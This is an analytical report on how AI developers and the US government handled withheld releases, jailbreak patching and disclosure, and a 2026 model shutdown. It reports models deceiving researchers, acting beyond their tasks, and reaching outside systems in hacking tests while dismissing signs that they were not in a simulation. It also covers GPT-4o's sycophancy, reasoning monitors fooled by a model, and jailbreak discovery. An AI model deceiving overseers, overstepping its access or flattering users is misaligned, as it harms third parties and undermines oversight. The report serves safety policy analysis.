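OpenAI withheld a model for a different reason. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions that went beyond its tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, where such behaviour may go unnoticed until it has done damage.

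OpenAI withheld the model, which removed all the risk it would have posed to customers. No rival could undo this decision by releasing something similar, because the danger came from the model's own behaviour.

OpenAI also had less to lose from the decision than it might have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation, so its customers already had new models. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The episode is good evidence that a leading developer will give up a planned release over alignment, but weaker evidence that it would do so with no replacement expected soon.

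### When a rival does not wait

A developer that withholds a model while competitors release similar ones loses customers and may prevent little harm. The leading companies have allowed for this in their safety policies, though in different ways.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would also have to find beforehand that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. The wording may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

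Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of the policy included a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the 2025 policy with a less firm one, which separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

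Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

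Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, which seems likely given how much each company keeps secret. Commercial pressure to release will also be strongest in these circumstances. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

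The policy does make it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members, must both approve. Anthropic must also say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

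Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called critical capability levels. The 2025 version similarly argues that the safeguards are worth much less to society if only some developers adopt them, so the company's own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Anthropic makes the fullest case for this kind of flexibility. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on leading models. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure can also mislead governments that plan around it. When attackers can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model mostly inconvenience honest users.

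However, a company that invokes such a clause is judging its competitors with incomplete information and a financial interest in finding them careless. One company's relaxation can also lead to others. Suppose three developers have strong safeguards and a fourth has weak ones. Each of the three could lower its safeguards to just above the fourth's and still be more protective than the fourth. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

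Clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards after a rival's release are easiest to defend when they cover one specific kind of help that is already freely available. They are hardest to defend when the company uses the release to loosen its safeguards in general, including those against misalignment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts both leave room for this broader use.

Events in August 2026 suggest that a developer can pause briefly without losing its position. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking risks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks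 first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid looking slow. Despite the pause, it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. No leading developer has tried a pause of six months or a year, which would be a much harder test.

### Risks before release

A release gate controls what outsiders can do with a model. It offers no protection while employees and evaluators use the model inside the company, and several models did harm at that stage.

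Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds for release. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database.

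Anthropic took some time to find out what had happened. After searching about 141,000 test records, it reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some records, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Only 9.2 million of those records showed signs of internet access, so the total is a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave given the chance. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

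Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also explained away strong evidence that they were not, and had pursued their task recklessly. Mythos 5 changed its behaviour little when researchers made the signs of a real network clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they were doing.

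Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, the company reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra internal after it failed its tests, but Mythos 5 passed and went to Glasswing partners. A release gate can only stop the misalignment that its tests reveal, and nobody had tested Mythos 5 on an exercise with mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real.

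Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which were built for public use, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a developer has to remove such safeguards to measure how dangerous a model is, so the tests that inform the deployment decision also expose the outside world to a model without them. The developer then has to rely on isolating the model from the internet, and in these tests that isolation failed.

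OpenAI had a similar experience during internal hacking tests, when an unreleased model reached external systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek.

Both companies have since tightened their internal controls. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. It also monitors everything its most capable models do inside the company, including their written reasoning. Anthropic introduced monitors that can stop a model mid-task, and in the company's tests these reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A separate set of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because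 the model's claim to be in a simulation was persuasive.

Outsiders know less about internal use than about releases. Anthropic's policy is to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, so employees may have been using the model for weeks before the public learns of the risks. Anthropic has also promised the US government early access to its most capable models for testing, but it ties that promise to broad release, so officials may first see a model after the company has already been using it internally.

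## Patching a hosted model after release

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected people to find jailbreaks. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company thought its cyber classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. This plan works only for a hosted model, whose safeguards the developer can change for every user at once.

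A jailbreak is harder to fix permanently than an ordinary software flaw. A programmer can often find and correct faulty lines of code, but a safety classifier has no such lines because it learns from examples where to draw the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests. Better examples make this boundary more accurate, but CNAS points out that no model gets it right everywhere. A patch therefore blocks one attack, and perhaps similar ones, but leaves other gaps for someone to find.

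### Finding and confirming a jailbreak

Developers try to find jailbreaks before attackers do, and much of this search is now automated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent over 700,000 hours of chip time looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI continues the search after release. Anthropic built an AI agent that tries to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. The agent succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8, and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic also trains its classifiers on attacks that such agents invent, so some jailbreaks fail before anyone outside the company has tried them.

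When an outsider reports a jailbreak, the developer first has to reproduce it by running the same attack and checking whether the model gives dangerous help. Some claims fail this check. Days after Fable 5's launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken it. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

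Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor model, describes 11 possible breaks that the testing company Trajectory Labs reported. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that one involved only permitted work and that six had produced no working exploit. In the other four, a second, weaker AI model had supplied decisive parts, so Anthropic did not count any of the exploits as the work of Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have got about as far without help, though it does not present this as a test result. If so, patching these breaks would achieve little.

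### Rating its severity

A confirmed jailbreak may require anything from a routine update to an immediate shutdown. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak's severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July it published Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

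| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or speeds experts up considerably |
| Breadth | How many different attacks it helps with | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
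| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can raise the level, for instance if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix, but it can't lower it. This rule is less strict than it looks, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0, however broad, easy and public the jailbreak is. Most disputes will therefore be about whether existing tools could have given the attacker the same help. Reasonable people can disagree about this, and the developer has an interest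 in the answer.

The discoverability score raises a jailbreak's severity rating once its finder publishes it. The higher rating correctly reflects the immediate danger, but a researcher who thinks the developer is too slow can raise the rating by going public, which the developer wants to avoid.

CNAS had published a different set of four criteria on 26 June. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth is depth, which is greatest if a jailbreak works throughout a long task the model carries out by itself, and least if it only gets an answer to a single question. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, although it makes a large practical difference, because an attacker who controls an agent for hours may not have to do the rest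 of the work that one forbidden answer would leave.

CNAS also recommends that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity.

### Building and testing the fix

Retraining a safety classifier is an attractive repair because it leaves the main model unchanged. Fable 5 has two layers of classifiers for hacking. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a separate AI model. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the request. To fix a jailbreak, the developer can add examples of the new attack, and variations on it, to the classifiers' training data. Anthropic gives extra weight to examples of long tasks because it considers such tasks the main route to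 widespread abuse.

To strengthen the main model's own refusals, developers have to further train a much larger model, so they may prefer to wait until the next release. OpenAI's record in 2026 fits this pattern. Without the surrounding safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July, resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessors. The improvement came from the system around it, including new classifiers, which blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI also improved the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

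Before installing a fix, the developer needs to check that the attack no longer works and that ordinary requests still do. Outsiders can help by repeating the first check, but they can't always complete it. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

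Once a fix for a hosted model is ready, rolling it out is easy because users don't have to install anything, though they do notice the side effects. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after a US government order in June blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Many of these interruptions are deliberate. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 distinguish four categories of request, and the safety margin covers much of the third and part of the fourth:

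| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spying software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, test attacks on a company's network | Block for the general public |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
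| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Security professionals do the work in the second category every day, and a classifier often can't distinguish them from criminals, because the difference is whether the system's owner gave permission. The third category is mostly useful to defenders, and Anthropic blocks part of it only as a margin for error. It made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

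Almost all the users the classifiers inconvenience are honest. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious and that the classifiers intervene in 5% of sessions, the upper end of what Anthropic expected at launch. They would then intervene 500 times per 10,000 sessions to stop one attacker. In the other 499 sessions, users still get an answer from Opus 4.8 in Fable 5's place, but a programmer who pays for the better model gets the weaker one just when the work touches on security.

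Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* nevertheless defends the trade. He found the safeguards overeager, but argued that the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all the time, because Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 with weaker protection. That argument is persuasive at launch, but less so once the developer has had months to make the classifiers more accurate.

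Patching can also mean removing a restriction that turned out to be broader than necessary, and Anthropic has loosened some of the rules. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets everyone search source code for flaws. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The safety margin remains wide because the new model is better at hacking. Anthropic reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 produced at launch, but they are still more common than with Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking.

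### How long jailbreaks take to find

AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested by December 2025, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The work was getting harder, though. Between two leading models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives a matching increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Later tests did not continue the trend:

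| Date | Target | Who searched | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Two models, six months apart | AISI | 10 minutes, then 7 hours | Universal jailbreak each time |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's improved defences | Testers for Anthropic | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, some narrow ones |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak for hacking |
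| June 2026 | Fable 5 | AISI | A few hours | Answers to single hacking questions |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | AISI | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Participants in a public contest | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

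Attackers' methods improved between January and April. In February AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find again, after defenders had been gaining ground. A system's record of resisting attacks reflects the methods available at the time, and a single new method can make that record obsolete.

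Even without a new method, a long search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it may seem. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,700 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 570 hours. Fourteen people working full time put in about 570 hours in a week. The number of attempts is even less informative, because both large searches averaged roughly 100 attempts an hour, and most of these were presumably quick variations rather than carefully planned attacks.

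The searchers' skill and tools also matter a great deal, which may help explain why AISI's specialists made progress within hours in June while the contest participants found so little. The participants also had a harder goal, getting the model to complete whole tasks, and they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale. In a private contest that Anthropic ran on Fable 5 itself, 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak.

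The time needed to break safeguards also depends on the subject. Davies reports that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes, so the time for a developer's best-defended subject is a poor guide to the rest. AISI warned against treating its times for Fable 5 as a measure of the model's robustness or comparing them with its tests of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The table is therefore better evidence that experts can still break new safeguards quickly than it is of which company has the better safeguards.

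On 9 July 2026 OpenAI called its GPT-5.6 safeguards its most robust yet. By early August someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

### How much of the time a model is exposed

The harm from a jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working as well as on how soon someone finds it. Suppose a new bypass appears on average *f* days after the last fix, and the developer takes *p* days to fix it. Each cycle lasts *f* + *p* days, and for *p* of them the bypass works:

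share of time exposed = *p* / (*f* + *p*)

If *f* is 30 days and the developer needs 3 days for a fix (*p*), the model is exposed 9% of the time. If the fix takes 14 days, the model is exposed 32% of the time. This share depends only on the ratio of *p* to *f*, so halving *p* reduces exposure as much as doubling *f*. The developer sets *p* within technical limits. Attackers largely set *f*, but a developer can lengthen it somewhat with a fix that covers a whole family of attacks instead of only the reported one.

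Thirty days may be optimistic for a model that skilled people are attacking. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt its jailbreak for an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards to work against the launch version. It was a narrow jailbreak for one task, tested on Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, so it is weak evidence about universal ones. But if *f* were 5 days, even a 3-day fix would leave the model exposed 38% of the time.

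The formula also assumes that the developer learns of a bypass as soon as it appears. If an attacker uses it secretly for *s* days first, the exposed share becomes (*s* + *p*) / (*f* + *s* + *p*). If *f* and *s* are both 30 days and the fix takes 3 days, the share is 52%. Cutting the fix to one day lowers it only to 51%, so in this case the developer would gain far more from learning of the bypass sooner.

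A model counts as "exposed" here if any bypass works, whether trivial or universal, so it makes more sense to calculate the share separately for each level of severity. Anthropic wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. For critical jailbreaks, *f* may be many months, while minor bypasses may exist almost all the time.

Developers publish little that outsiders could use to estimate *p*. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan already had a section on rapid response. Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch for important reports around the clock. OpenAI promises to reproduce, mitigate and retest reported jailbreaks. Neither promise includes a number of days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the government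 order, but that is a poor measure of how long a fix takes, because Anthropic had taken the model offline in the meantime and the decision to restore it was not Anthropic's alone.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that neither the public nor policymakers can see how quickly companies respond. They want an independent organisation to publish how long companies take to fix jailbreaks in each model. These times would be most useful alongside the severity of each jailbreak, since a company could otherwise improve its average by quickly fixing many trivial ones.

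### Where to report a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have no good way to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. They write partly from their own frustrating experience, so their account gives only one side, but many of their complaints concern published rules that anyone can check.

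Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, this route is a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. OpenAI opened one for GPT-5.5's biology safeguards in April 2026. Its stated aim was to find and quickly repair any universal jailbreak, and it was limited to researchers who were invited or whose applications were accepted. Both companies require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them.

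A temporary ban on publication protects the public, because a working jailbreak for weapons advice is dangerous until the developer fixes it. A permanent ban is much harder to justify, and it leaves unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose models have the same weakness. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the manufacturer repaired it, but could privately tell other affected companies.

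Anthropic's rules for jailbreaks that help with hacking are much closer to this tradition. Since the June order it has run a separate programme for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference, since weapons jailbreaks are no less serious. A more charitable explanation is that details of a biological jailbreak could stay dangerous for longer, but that would justify a longer delay before publication, not a permanent ban.

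The hacking programme doesn't pay participants, and Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing problems of this kind "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no confirmation that anyone had read the report. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google is right that making a model robust in general takes long-term work, but that is no reason to forgo blocking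 reported attacks, which a company can often do quickly.

SpaceXAI asks people to report jailbreaks by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fail to respond partly because they fear lawsuits, since recording a danger creates evidence that the company knew about it. They do not show that this was the reason here, and an overworked or badly organised team could also explain the lack of a reply.

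Even when a report reaches the right people, the developer controls what happens next. Companies grade severity themselves, often by rules they don't publish, and according to Gleave they dispute outsiders' ratings and don't guarantee to act. They also like to advertise that their models have withstood testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Anthropic's published scale is an improvement because outsiders can at least apply the same criteria and point out where they disagree. The independent appeal that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would go further.

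In the longer term, they want a clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and set a limited period of secrecy. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software security since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool can shorten the secret period *s* for several companies at once, but only if they respond to the reports.

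### Rolling back GPT-4o

A developer can sometimes correct bad behaviour by restoring an earlier version of the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day, so the episode lasted about five days.

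The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. The company later explained that it had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

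The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had a version without the worst of the flattery and could restore it without first understanding the cause. Rolling back would rarely help against a new jailbreak, since an older version may have the same weakness and will often have worse safeguards. Also, unlike with a jailbreak, nobody was trying to bring the flattery back, so OpenAI's next task was to keep its own training from producing it again.

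## Deadlines set by governments

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, and Anthropic couldn't bring the model back until officials accepted the repair. By contrast, OpenAI decided for itself when to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, on 9 June. It had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

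Amazon reported this to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan in *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government learned of the finding when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The government treats giving a foreigner access to a model as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

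| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who set the date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak | Amazon |
| 12 June, 5:21pm Eastern Time | The export control order reached Anthropic | The US government |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Both models went offline | Anthropic, to comply with the order |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5's return for some US organisations | The US government |
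| 30 June | The controls ended | The US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | Anthropic, once the controls had ended |

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only making small adjustments. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed, and Anthropic had to make further changes. Several other agencies also had to approve the result.

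The fix was the new safety classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic reports that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The settlement burdened programmers because the classifier also flags more harmless requests.

The order also hurt defenders, who lost access to Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies were allowed to use the model from 26 June, after two weeks without it. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. The order did not cover the company's older models, which limited the damage.

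The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were uneasy about how many organisations had access to Mythos, and especially about access by a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic had also been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

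### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had opened up part of the safety margin but none of the hacking ability that made Mythos special.

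On the severity scale that Anthropic published in July, a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating. But Anthropic drew up the scale after the dispute, so it can't serve as an independent judgment.

Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's test results, because Anthropic measured what the researchers had obtained, while the officials were apparently worried about what somebody might obtain next from a much stronger model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a report that the government suspected a China-linked group of having used the jailbreak. The evidence for this is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised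 Chinese access to Mythos with it.

Several outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She thought the government's response was out of proportion because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. CNAS was more cautious, calling the severity contested while the models were still offline. It recommended a standing process to replace decisions made in a crisis.

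CAISI's position is less clear. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the official quoted by Axios said CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first changes. Both accounts may be accurate, because safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique. The same official said the government also ran its own tests, but the public accounts do not include the results. On the published evidence, Anthropic was right about the reported technique, but its comparison can't show whether a more determined attacker would have got further.

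### Whether Anthropic was slow

The administration and Anthropic disagree even about when they started talking. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

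Anthropic spent that afternoon arguing that the finding was minor. One source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That may be true, and a voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than 19 days offline did.

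It is less fair to blame Anthropic for failing to repair the model in time, because ninety minutes is enough to switch a model off but hardly enough to retrain and test a classifier. The order came only three days after launch, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks.

The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems, and was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied but objected to the procedure. It wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

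A sudden shutdown can also discourage companies from reporting problems. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, who warned that AI developers might become less open with the government. If a developer expects a confirmed jailbreak to take its best model off the market, it has a strong reason to call the jailbreak trivial or not look very hard for others.

### The executive order of 2 June

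Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on how the government would examine new models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director decides, partly from classified tests of hacking ability, which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners.

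The 30 days therefore come before a limited release such as Project Glasswing as well as a general launch. The period was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that administration officials accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" this order. But Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow on 12 June, because the agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design one.

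The order did not protect developers from the shutdown either. It specifies that its section on model releases does not authorise mandatory licences or advance approval, but it leaves intact the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these, its power over exports, so a company that relied on the word "voluntary" could still have its model shut down the same day.

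OpenAI soon had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. In late June the administration pushed the company to limit the model to organisations that the government had approved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. But Tom's Hardware cited sources who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

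After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the company had received a green light. A White House official rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". In practice, OpenAI waited until the government was satisfied, as Anthropic had.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August. It covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the 30-day review, the developer has to restrict its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. These rules address harm during internal testing, which has already occurred with some models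 and which a release gate alone would miss. But officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so much of the internal use may already have happened before the review starts.

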